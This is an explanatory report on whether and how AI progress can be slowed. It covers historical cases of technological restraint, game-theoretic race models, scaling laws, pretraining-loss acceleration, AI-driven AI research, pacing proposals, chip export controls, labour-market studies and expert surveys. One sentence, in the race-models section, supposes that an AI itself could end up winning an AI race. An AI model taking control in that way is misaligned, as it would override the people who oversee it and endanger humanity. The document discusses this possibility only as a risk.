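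*Preparing for Launch*, from the US think tank IFP, argues that where and in what order AI capabilities arrive may matter as much as which ones arrive. It therefore recommends that the United States speed up beneficial and defensive technologies. Arthur's model supports this advice only where early adoption makes a technology better or more useful. If defensive tools don't improve with use, an early subsidy will make them available sooner but won't give them a lasting advantage.

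### Technologies that societies held back

The research group AI Impacts, in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, collects cases in which an actor declined a technology that offered it substantial value because of harms that would mostly have fallen on others. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, lists about ten kinds of valuable technology that concerns about safety or ethics have slowed, and concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people commonly think.

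Five cases show how much restraint can vary.

| Technology | What stopped | Who stopped it | For how long | Cost of stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA (combining genes from different organisms) | Certain experiments | Biologists, then research funders | Under a year, followed by strict rules that funders soon relaxed | A short delay to research |
| Human reproductive cloning | Attempts to produce a cloned child | National legislatures and the scientific community | Since 1997 | Little that anyone can measure |
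| Supersonic airliners | An American airliner, and supersonic passenger flights over US land | Congress and the aviation regulator | From the early 1970s, for about five decades | Slower long-distance travel |
| Nuclear power | New reactors in the United States, all reactors in Italy and Germany | Regulators, voters and governments | 35 years between new US projects; since 1990 in Italy and 2023 in Germany | Billions of dollars and, by some estimates, thousands of lives a year |
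| Genetically modified crops in the European Union | Nearly all cultivation | Governments, under pressure from consumers and campaigners | Since the late 1990s | Lost income for some farmers, with no agreed total |

A determinist can reply that these technologies offered too little to be worth fighting for, or that restraint only delayed them. The Mechanize founders make the first argument about nuclear power and cloning. Each reply is right about some of the cases.

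Scientists only delayed recombinant DNA research, though they did change how it was done. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments, because nobody knew whether the altered bacteria would be dangerous. The following February, about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under safety rules. Scientists matched the precautions in each laboratory to the risk of the experiment, and for riskier work they used weakened bacteria that would struggle to survive outside. By 1978 researchers had produced human insulin in bacteria, and American regulators approved it as a medicine in 1982.

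Human cloning has stayed off limits for much longer. Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, and nobody has credibly claimed to have cloned a person since. Grace finds cloning and the genetic modification of humans especially telling because many countries have held back without an explicit agreement, even though she thinks these technologies would make them more competitive. A court in China imprisoned a scientist who had edited the genes of human embryos that became babies. But the determinist is probably right that countries would gain little from cloning, since a clone has no obvious advantage over anyone else. Genetic modification could offer more if it made people much healthier or more able, so continued restraint there would be stronger evidence for Grace's view.

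Congress stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, but Britain and France went ahead with Concorde, which carried passengers from 1976 until 2003. It burned so much fuel per passenger that only their two national airlines flew it regularly. This supports the claim that supersonic airliners offered only a small advantage, but regulators helped to make it small. In 1973 the United States banned civilian supersonic flights over land because of the noise, which closed routes such as New York to Los Angeles. The size of a technology's advantage can therefore depend on the law as well as on engineering. In 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the regulator to lift the ban.

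Nuclear power is harder for a determinist to explain, because countries with access to similar technology used it very differently. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) reports that France gets 70% of its electricity from nuclear reactors, under a plan its government announced without parliamentary debate after the 1973 oil crisis. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and Italy had closed all four of its plants by 1990. When a later government tried to build new ones, 94% of voters rejected the plan.

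In the United States, the nuclear regulator kept adding safety requirements, sometimes to reactors already under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. AI Impacts estimates that getting 20% of American electricity from cheaper nuclear plants instead of coal would have saved about $16 billion a year ($20 on each of about 800 million megawatt-hours) and prevented about 20,000 deaths a year through cleaner air. This rough savings estimate assumes that different regulation would have made reactors much cheaper, and the saving almost disappears if the reactors replace natural gas instead of coal.

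The evidence for Germany is more direct, because the country closed nuclear plants that were already running. A study that AI Impacts cites found that shutting about half of them raised operating costs by $1.6 billion a year and caused 1,100 more deaths a year from air pollution. Avoiding nuclear waste and the risk of accidents was worth about $0.2 billion a year.

The Mechanize founders' explanation, that coal and gas were adequate substitutes for nuclear power, doesn't account for the many deaths those fuels cause. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* suggests a better explanation, and calls it the biggest reason to doubt that such cases show people resisting a strong temptation. Much of the benefit of nuclear power would have been better public health, which an electricity company can't sell. The total gain would have been large, but the people who could have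 built the reactors would have received only part of it.

Restraint can also become self-reinforcing, through the same mechanism as in Arthur's model. Nuclear reactors were getting cheaper as companies built more of them, until regulation and public opposition slowed construction around 1970. AI Impacts argues that building fewer plants gave the industry fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply and safely, which left nuclear power less able to compete. Removing the restrictions later would not immediately give the industry the experience it missed. It is therefore too simple to say that nuclear power was only delayed, even though some countries have reconsidered, including Belgium, which repealed its phase-out law in 2025.

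Genetically modified crops fall somewhere in between. The European Union stopped approving new ones for several years around 2000, and since 2015 it has let member states ban even approved crops from their fields. European farmers now grow only one kind commercially, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain. Europe's livestock farmers import large amounts of genetically modified soya for feed, so Europe has rejected growing these crops much more than using them. The gain from growing them was probably modest, and farm subsidies protected European growers from some of the competition. Even so, more than 25 years of competition from American farmers, who adopted the crops quickly, have not forced Europe to follow.

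Geoengineering might be a better test of the claim that countries adopt any technology worth having. AI Impacts estimates that spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet, one proposed method, would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and bring a large country benefits of at least tens of billions. No country has done it, and opposition from climate scientists and campaigners held back even the research. The restraint depended heavily on scientific opinion. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering, the number of papers about it rose more than twentyfold in two years. But the cooling might also have serious side effects, so governments may simply doubt that it is worth the risk.

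Valuable technologies can also be delayed when nobody opposes them. Grace notes that Alexander Fleming saw the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. In 1930 bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans. This is good evidence that a large benefit to society does not guarantee fast development. It is less informative about AI, because investors have already noticed the potential benefits and are spending heavily to obtain them.

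AI Impacts expects companies to capture more of the value of AI than of nuclear power or geoengineering, which would make restraint harder. A commenter on the LessWrong post *muddling along is more likely than dystopia* adds that a company can train and deploy an AI system within a year and probably break even a few years later. Policymakers would therefore find it harder to win support for strict rules than they did with nuclear power. Enforcement may also be harder, because inspectors can recognise a nuclear plant early in its construction, but a data centre training a new AI model may look much like one updating a search engine.

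Partial success may also help less with AI than with nuclear power. Stopping half of all nuclear plants would cut their waste by about half. But if a single powerful AI system could endanger the whole world, a rule that stopped most developers could still fail to prevent that danger.

Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison for a technology that offers a large military advantage. Grace cites non-proliferation as evidence that countries can coordinate. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, while others, such as Germany and Japan, could build them but have not. A determinist can point out that Germany and Japan both rely on American protection and that the leading military powers all have nuclear weapons.

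### Races that nobody wants

Competition doesn't always force rivals to race. Suppose two countries each decide whether to race to build a powerful AI system or hold back. In each cell below, the first number is Country 1's payoff and the second is Country 2's.

| | Country 2 holds back | Country 2 races |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1 holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Country 1 races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

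If Country 2 holds back, Country 1 gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If Country 2 races, Country 1 gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, and the same is true for Country 2. Both therefore race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to hold back doesn't help, because each country would do better by breaking it.

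If the payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 2.5, perhaps because an AI system built in a hurry is more likely to go wrong, Country 1 does better by holding back when Country 2 holds back, since 3 is more than 2.5. It still prefers to race if Country 2 races. There are now two stable outcomes, one where both countries hold back and one where both race, and the result depends on what each expects the other to do.

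If p is the probability that Country 1 gives to Country 2 holding back, Country 1's expected payoffs are:

- **Holding back:** 3p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 2p
- **Racing:** 2.5p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 0.5p

Holding back is the better choice for a country only if its rival is more than two-thirds likely to hold back too. A country that puts that likelihood at 60% would therefore race, even though both countries would be better off if neither raced.

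Verification can turn the first game into something like the second. Suppose inspectors have a 75% chance of detecting a secret race early enough for the other country to catch up, which leaves both with 2. Racing alone has a payoff of 4 if undetected, so the cheat's expected payoff is 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 2 = 2.5. The expected payoff for the country that held back rises from 1 to 1.75. That country now needs to be only slightly more than 1/3 confident that its rival will hold back, instead of 2/3. Inspections that detect cheating less than half the time would not be enough, because the cheat would still expect more than the 3 each country gets when both hold back.

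Repetition can have a similar effect. If the countries play the original game repeatedly, and each would respond to cheating by racing forever, both can keep holding back as long as they value the next round at least half as much as the current one. This won't work if a single round could give the winner a permanent advantage, because there would be no later round to punish cheating. People who expect one AI breakthrough to settle the contest therefore have more reason to fear a prisoner's dilemma than people who expect a long series of smaller advances.

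Grace varies the payoffs to explore how the danger of the technology changes the game. In an "arms race", building weapons costs 1 unit, and a country that builds alone takes all 10 units of its rival's wealth. In a "suicide race", building destroys everything both countries have. A "safety-or-suicide race" falls between the two, with a 50% chance that building destroys everything. A country that builds alone here loses 1 unit on average, so it does better to hold back if its rival does.

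With the same payoffs, the game changes as the chance of destruction, d, rises. A country that builds alone can expect 9 − 20d, while both get 0 if neither builds. Below a 45% chance of destruction, each country does better by building, whatever its rival does. Between 45% and 90%, each wants to do whatever the other does. Above 90%, neither wants to build, whatever its rival does.

These thresholds depend on how bad destruction is compared with defeat. Grace's game treats them as equally bad, a loss of 10 units each, and Grace stresses that the numbers are invented. If a country considered destruction more than 17 times as bad as losing everything to its rival, holding back together would be stable at a risk of only 5%, although the country would still race if it expected its rival to race. So even if two governments accept the same estimate of the risk, one that regards a rival's victory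 as almost as bad as extinction could see a prisoner's dilemma where the other sees a chance to cooperate.

Observers disagree about AI for similar reasons. The Mechanize founders expect large gains for whoever automates first, so their view is closest to the prisoner's dilemma. The blogger Scott Alexander, whose objections Grace summarises, worried that campaigns to slow AI would mostly affect the United States and the more careful companies, letting reckless developers reach advanced AI first. Grace thinks it is far from obvious that AI is an arms race. In *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, Grace (2023) points out that one side can win a conventional arms race, whereas the AI itself could end up winning an AI race.

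Grace also built a model in which developers divide their effort between safety and speed. In one example, AI whose goals conflict with people's has a 7% chance of causing doom, and one developer puts everything into speed. The other developer's best strategy is to put everything into safety, even though it will then certainly finish second, because half the benefit of its safety work also reaches its rival. The result would change if the rival ignored the safety research or if the rival's victory were much worse than the model assumes.

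Grace also notes that if the United States would slow down but fears that China would not, China is in a good position to propose that both slow down. Such a proposal would not work in the prisoner's dilemma without enforcement, but it could be enough in the game with two stable outcomes, provided that each government believed the other preferred holding back together to winning alone.

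## What sets the pace and spread of AI, and how far policy can change them

Whether a company, a law or a treaty could slow AI depends on what makes it advance. Developers need compute, good algorithms, data and the money to pay for them. Governments can count and restrict chips much more easily than ideas. A developer that runs short of one input will try to use more of another.

### Compute, money and scaling laws

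If the compute used to train the largest models keeps growing fivefold a year, it will grow 125-fold (5³) from 2027 to 2030 and about 3,100-fold (5⁵) from 2025 to 2030. Projections for 2030 therefore depend heavily on their starting date, and two that look very different may use the same growth rate.

The computing power used in the largest training runs can't keep growing this fast indefinitely. If the largest run used 1% of the world's AI computing power and grew fivefold a year, while the world's total grew 2.5-fold, its share would double every year, reaching 32% after five years and 64% after six. In the seventh year it would need more computing power than exists. Developers could postpone this by training for longer, but a model that takes two years to train may be out of date when it is finished.

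Money could run out sooner. If the price of a unit of compute falls by 30% a year while the compute used in the largest run grows fivefold, each year's largest run is 3.5 times as expensive as the last (5 × 0.7), and a $1 billion run becomes a $43 billion run within three years. Bengio and colleagues report that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. If the returns disappoint, that money could disappear without any change in the law.

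Developers keep buying compute because of scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors fall as its training grows. Researchers measure those errors with the loss, which some call log-perplexity. To calculate it, they run the model on text it wasn't trained on, and at each point the model gives a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A model that always gave the right piece a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 90% would have a loss of 0.11.

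In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues found that the loss L fell with compute C roughly according to a power law:

L = a × C^(−0.05)

Here a is a constant. Ten times as much compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a fall of 11%. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰ times as much compute, or about a million times. The loss therefore falls predictably, but each further reduction of the same size takes more compute than the last.

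Researchers found scaling laws through experiments, and no known principle guarantees that these patterns will continue. Researchers have already revised the details once. In 2022, a team at DeepMind found that earlier work had underestimated the value of extra data, which meant that companies had been building models too large for the amount of text they trained them on.

The laws also predict only a model's loss, not what the model will be able to do. Huxiu's *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site, reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's own test data, that GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and that transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared below 0.8. OpenAI learned this by building the models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer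 Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

### Better algorithms and better data

A developer can also get more out of each unit of compute. A new method that reaches the same performance with half the compute has the same effect as doubling the number of chips. The two gains multiply, so a developer with five times the compute and a method twice as efficient can do what would once have taken ten times the compute.

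Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to separate the contributions of better data and better model designs. They took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on different combinations, such as an old recipe with new data, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, while better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became about 44 times as efficient overall, or 1.9 times as efficient each year.

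These models were tiny, trained with less than a millionth of the compute used for the largest ones, and some methods may help only at a larger scale. Patel and Han also used public recipes and data, whereas the leading companies keep their best ones secret. But if data matters this much at the frontier too, governments have some influence over algorithmic progress, because copyright and privacy law affect which data a company can use.

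Both experiments and scaling laws mostly concern pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training algorithm strengthens whatever led to success. They used this method to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a scale of overall capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

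The new stage also changed the debate about whether AI progress was stalling. In late 2024 there were reports that larger pretraining runs no longer gave good returns. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-4.5 seemed to confirm this when OpenAI released it in February 2025, because it was very large and many people found it disappointing. People who then predicted a general slowdown were considering only pretraining, which is one of several ways to improve a model.

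### Signs of acceleration

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that the best score on the index had grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than in the two years before. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. Both changes came roughly when developers turned to reasoning models.

In another analysis, however, Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML, a benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. This may be because developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on tasks like this. If so, the acceleration on other measures depended partly on what companies chose to train their models to do.

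In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist published figures that companies normally keep private. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, gave the pretraining losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of the company's code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to these losses, leaving out one internal model. By their fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Under the power law, the loss should fall by less each year if compute grows at a steady rate, so the acceleration needs an explanation.

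One possible explanation is that AI has begun to speed up AI research. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, gives a more ordinary explanation, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. In this account, once OpenAI solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once and then use its existing computing power. The company's president similarly described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming together. Mowshowitz notes that pretraining had changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, which also fits this account. A company that is catching up can improve very quickly for a while without being able to sustain that pace.

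The size of the break is also uncertain. The Swedish news site Techkoll, in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), reports that METR's estimates range from four to ten times the earlier rate, depending on how one fits the trend. Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but the change was less clear. Neither the Epoch index nor METR's capability index shows a matching break. METR's researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use the text they write while working on a problem, and that this ability can raise benchmark scores while the loss barely changes. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the break might be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI's test sample is small.

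OpenAI's pretraining clearly improved quickly in 2026, but "seven times faster" describes one company's loss on one set of data. For AI as a whole, a figure closer to two is easier to defend. Huxiu reports that METR estimated the capabilities of Anthropic's models were growing at 1.9 times their earlier rate, and left several explanations open.

### When AI does AI research

The most important of those explanations is a feedback loop. If better AI does more of the research that produces better AI, progress could speed up by itself. Whether it does depends on which of two opposing effects is stronger, as a simple equation can show.

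Suppose that AI does all of a company's research and that the company's stock of chips stays the same. Let A be the capability of its AI. Better AI does more research, so total research effort grows in proportion to A^f. But researchers usually make the easier discoveries first, so the effort that each further 1% improvement takes also grows, in proportion to A^d. The growth rate of A is effort divided by difficulty:

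growth rate = k × A^f ÷ A^d = k × A^(f − d)

Here k is a constant. Progress speeds up if f is greater than d, meaning that research effort grows faster than the problems get harder. If f equals d, capability grows at a steady percentage rate. If f is less than d, progress slows down even though AI does all the research.

Small differences in these numbers have large consequences. Suppose the first doubling of capability takes 12 months. With f = 1 and d = 0.5, the next doublings take about 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months. With f = 0.5 and d = 1, they take about 17, 24 and 34 months. In the accelerating case, the equation implies infinitely many doublings within about 41 months. That can't happen, so some limit that the equation leaves out would have to take effect first.

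Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into three links: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. The first two links together determine f. Compute matters most in the second, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Suppose that doubling capability triples the available labour, but a shortage of chips limits the rise in total effort to 20%. Then f is only 0.26, since 2^0.26 is about 1.2, and progress will slow unless the difficulty of making new discoveries rises very slowly.

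METR's report on Anthropic led Davidson to expect AI to take over AI research sooner. It also made him think it more likely that progress would accelerate afterwards, though this view shifted less. Davidson thinks that extra AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress without a shortage of compute getting in the way. That would refute economists who expected such a shortage to slow progress almost immediately, but it could still do so later. He also notes that some algorithms may only work at larger scales, in which case researchers couldn't discover them without more chips.

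The blogger nostalgebraist doubts that AI labour caused the doubling, in a reply to the METR report later added to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. AI agents were then too weak to have helped much, and nobody credited them with the speedup. Anthropic's rate of progress doubled in late 2025. If each company sped up once, and by a similar amount, the obvious explanation for Anthropic's speedup is that it adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later.

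Davidson's partial answer is that if AI did not supply the extra labour, the same research effort must now produce more progress, which strengthens the third link instead. But reinforcement learning may have been a single large discovery that raised the rate of progress without making the next discovery any easier. In that case, it would be weak evidence about whether the loop will accelerate.

Better evidence would come from the companies' own research. Huxiu reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in October 2026, up from 23% in March. This shows the first link getting stronger, but not how much faster the research went, because people may still have had to choose the tasks, check the results and wait for experiments to finish.

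The feedback loop makes some choices matter more to AI's path and others less. If progress is about to accelerate, rules that keep new models out of AI research could have a large effect, but a law that takes a government two years to draft may come after most of the change has happened.

### What a delay buys

A simple calculation gives a rough estimate of the delay a restriction on compute could cause. If training compute grows g-fold a year, a policy that cuts it once by a factor of k sets the trend back by ln k ÷ ln g years. With fivefold growth, halving compute delays the trend by about five months, and cutting it to a tenth delays it by about 17 months. Slowing the growth rate has a larger effect. If compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, an increase that takes three years at the fivefold rate would take more than five.

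Companies have also begun to try delays. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei 2026) that developers should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. In November, he announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks while continuing its other research. He also committed the company, as an experiment, to waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for AI research, and suggested that the law should require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days.

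The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, put these measures into its model. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect. The waiting periods postpone them by much longer.

| Wait before using a new model for AI research | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
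|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The 14-day wait is a third as long as the pretraining delay but gains several times as much time, probably because the pretraining delay happens only once and leaves the feedback loop running. Researchers can keep improving their methods during that delay, so the training run starts later but produces a better model. A waiting period interrupts the loop every time the AI improves, so the lost days accumulate.

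The results depend on some favourable assumptions. They assume that the 60-to-90-day rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model, which Lifland calls generous. A company that could update a model a little at a time without triggering the rule would lose much less time. The 14-day figures assume that the wait stays in force throughout the period of rapid progress, whereas Anthropic has promised only an experiment. All the figures are medians of wide distributions and depend on how strong the feedback loop is. If progress relies more on large pretraining runs than assumed, a six-week delay would set progress back by closer to six weeks.

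Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project wants the world to delay superintelligence until 2040, so the group is not neutral, and a finding that voluntary measures achieve little helps its argument. But in the same model, the waiting periods have a real effect, and Lifland describes Amodei's plan as a step in the right direction.

Limiting a single input also encourages developers to work around the limit. Pachocki proposed that companies agree on common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but pointed out that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. According to Lorica's summary, Anthropic sees two problems with a limit on pretraining: companies would have a reason to put more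 effort into reinforcement learning, which brings its own safety problems, and they could use the wait to find better training methods. Some of the lost progress would then return as soon as the limit rose.

Competition from other countries also limits how far one country can slow AI by itself. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland replies that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so a slowdown that long would probably require an international agreement. Both think American policy could gain some time, but they disagree about whether a delay short enough to preserve the American lead would be long enough to make AI safe.

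### Export controls on chips

A country can try to slow its rival's AI development instead of its own. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment needed to make them. It has since tightened and relaxed the rules several times.

China has much less computing power than the United States. The United Nations panel estimates that the United States has 75% of the capacity of known AI clusters and China has 15%, so the United States has five times as much. If training compute grows fivefold a year, that gap equals about one year of growth. The conversion is rough, because a country can concentrate its chips on a few large training runs or spread them across many users. China may also have clusters that it does not disclose.

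The export controls didn't cause the whole gap. China's chipmakers were already years behind the best manufacturers in Taiwan when the controls began, and American technology companies were spending more on data centres than anyone else. The Chinese government has also discouraged companies from buying some of the American chips they could legally import, to help domestic suppliers. And because advanced chips were in short supply, some of those that China could not buy went to American companies. The controls may therefore have widened the gap partly by increasing the American total.

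There is still good reason to think that the export controls had a large effect. Chinese companies had the money for more chips and wanted to buy them. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that its problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than a lack of funds. The controls on equipment are also part of the reason China's own chipmakers have progressed slowly. The most advanced chips require extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes, and the Netherlands has not allowed it to sell them to China.

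Measuring the controls' effect properly requires estimating how many chips China would have bought without them and how many the manufacturers could have supplied. Comparing the two countries' data centres today can't provide either number.

The controls seem to have had less effect on what Chinese AI can do. Companies can rent computing power abroad, smuggle chips, learn from published research and train models on the outputs of better ones. They can also use their chips more efficiently. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which attracted worldwide attention, on about 2,000 chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first version of the controls. A shortage of computing power gave DeepSeek more reason to look for efficient methods, but the company could have done more with the same methods and more chips.

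Export controls are one of the clearest examples of policy changing who has AI capabilities. They are weaker evidence that policy can prevent a capability from being developed, since American companies kept working on the technology. The controls may even have made it harder to reach an agreement to slow down, if they convinced China's leaders that the United States wanted to win rather than to reduce a shared danger.

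### How AI spreads, and what happens to jobs

An AI capability can reach users quickly once it exists. The United Nations panel notes that ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, whereas electricity took decades to reach most households. More than a billion people now use conversational AI every week. But Bengio and colleagues report that in some countries over half the population uses AI, while across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America the share is probably below 10%.

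Such gaps do not have to last, but cheaper models alone won't close them. A hospital needs reliable electricity, digital records and trained staff before an AI system can help its patients. The panel argues that countries benefit from AI only if they also invest in areas such as skills, data and new ways of working. Governments have more influence over these areas than over AI research, because they run schools and hospitals, buy technology and write employment law.

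The panel sees evidence of this influence in the labour market, where it attributes the contrast between American and Danish workers to their countries' institutions. Looking at how economists obtained the results helps to check whether that explanation is right.

The main American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do and tracked employment in each group after late 2022, using monthly records on millions of workers from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations, such as software development, fell relative to employment in the least exposed ones. Older workers in the same occupations saw no such decline.

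A 15% relative decline does not mean that 15% of these young people lost their jobs. If employment grew by 10% in the least exposed occupations and fell by 6.5% in the most exposed, the relative decline would be 15%, because 0.935 ÷ 1.10 is 0.85. Much of the decline could come from companies hiring fewer graduates rather than dismissing anyone.

The study has no data on which employers used AI. It compares occupations, so anything else that hurt the occupations exposed to AI at the same time could look like an effect of AI. For example, technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022. The decline remained when the study compared occupations within the same company and when it excluded computing jobs. These results make the interest-rate explanation less likely, but they don't rule out every other change that affected young office workers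 across many companies.

For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces, in 11 occupations exposed to AI, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They compared workers who used AI chatbots with those who didn't, and workplaces that encouraged chatbots with those that didn't, before and after the tools appeared. They found almost no effect on earnings or hours, and could rule out average changes of more than about 2%. Users saved only about 3% of their working time.

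The American study measured whether young people have fewer jobs in exposed occupations, while the Danish study measured whether workers in exposed occupations earn less or work less if they or their employers have adopted AI. A Danish company that kept all its staff but stopped hiring graduates might show almost no change in average earnings or hours. The Danish comparison would also miss any effect that AI had on adopters and non-adopters alike, for example if every company in an industry delayed hiring because it expected AI to improve.

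Both results could be correct even if AI had the same effects in the two countries. Karger and colleagues describe a similar decline among young Danes, which makes this more plausible and would leave no difference in employment to attribute to the two countries' institutions.

A better test would use the same method, age group, occupations and period for both countries. Even then, two countries would not be enough, because Denmark and the United States also differ in their industries and in how quickly companies adopted AI. Economists would need to compare many countries, or study a change in the law that affected only some workers.

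Danish institutions would not necessarily protect young workers' jobs. Danish employers can dismiss staff more easily than employers in many other European countries. The government instead provides generous unemployment benefits and retraining to people who lose their jobs. Institutions like these could greatly affect a young programmer's income and next job while barely affecting whether a company hires programmers.

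## What AI experts disagree about, and how surveys measure it

Employment records can show how AI has affected young workers so far, but not how it will affect them by 2030. To study the future, researchers have to ask people for forecasts. The results depend on who replies and how researchers word the questions and combine the answers, so some apparent disagreement about AI comes from the surveys.

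### Who replies

In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked the 100 most-cited AI researchers when machines would be able to do most human jobs. In their invitation, reprinted in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), they warned that the results would reflect researchers' views only if nearly everybody answered, and they asked people to respond "especially" if they considered the exercise futile. Only 29 of the 100 responded. If researchers who consider such forecasts futile don't respond, a survey will make the field look more confident about forecasting than it is.

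Researchers can partly check for this problem by comparing the people who answered with those who didn't. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) invited all 2,652 authors at two leading machine-learning conferences to take its survey. Those who replied had less influential publication records and were more likely to work at universities. Overrepresenting universities could matter now, because researchers at AI companies see models that outsiders have not used.

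The newest large survey had an even lower response rate. Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 economists and AI professionals to complete a survey that took eight hours on average and paid $100 an hour. Only 147 (3%) finished it, and 121 of those met the study's criteria. The economists among them were younger and less cited than those invited, and more of them were European. Karger and colleagues weighted the answers to correct for experience and location, which changed the results little. They could not correct for unrecorded traits, such as interest in AI.

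Many surveys also include superforecasters, people who have proved unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments. They usually know less about AI than the experts but have a better record of putting probabilities on events. They earned that record mostly on geopolitical questions that resolved fairly soon, so it is weaker evidence that their forecasts for 2050 will be accurate.

### The wording of the question

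In October 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed people who had recently published at six leading AI venues. They received 2,778 replies, a response rate of about 15%, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation.

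The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that they could do every occupation by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should also be able to do every occupation, yet the dates are 69 years apart. Differences between the two groups of respondents can't explain the gap, because the researchers assigned the questions at random. Perhaps the word "occupation" makes people think of trust and legal responsibility, although both questions asked what would be feasible rather than what employers would adopt. A politician who hears only the 2047 date will consider how AI could affect today's schoolchildren, but may do nothing after hearing only the 2116 date.

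Both dates had changed a lot since the survey a year earlier, when they were 2060 and 2164. The 2023 survey covered more venues, but respondents from the two original conferences answered much like everyone else, so the wider sample probably did not cause the change. All of these forecasts are now historical evidence, since respondents made them before reasoning models and capable AI agents existed.

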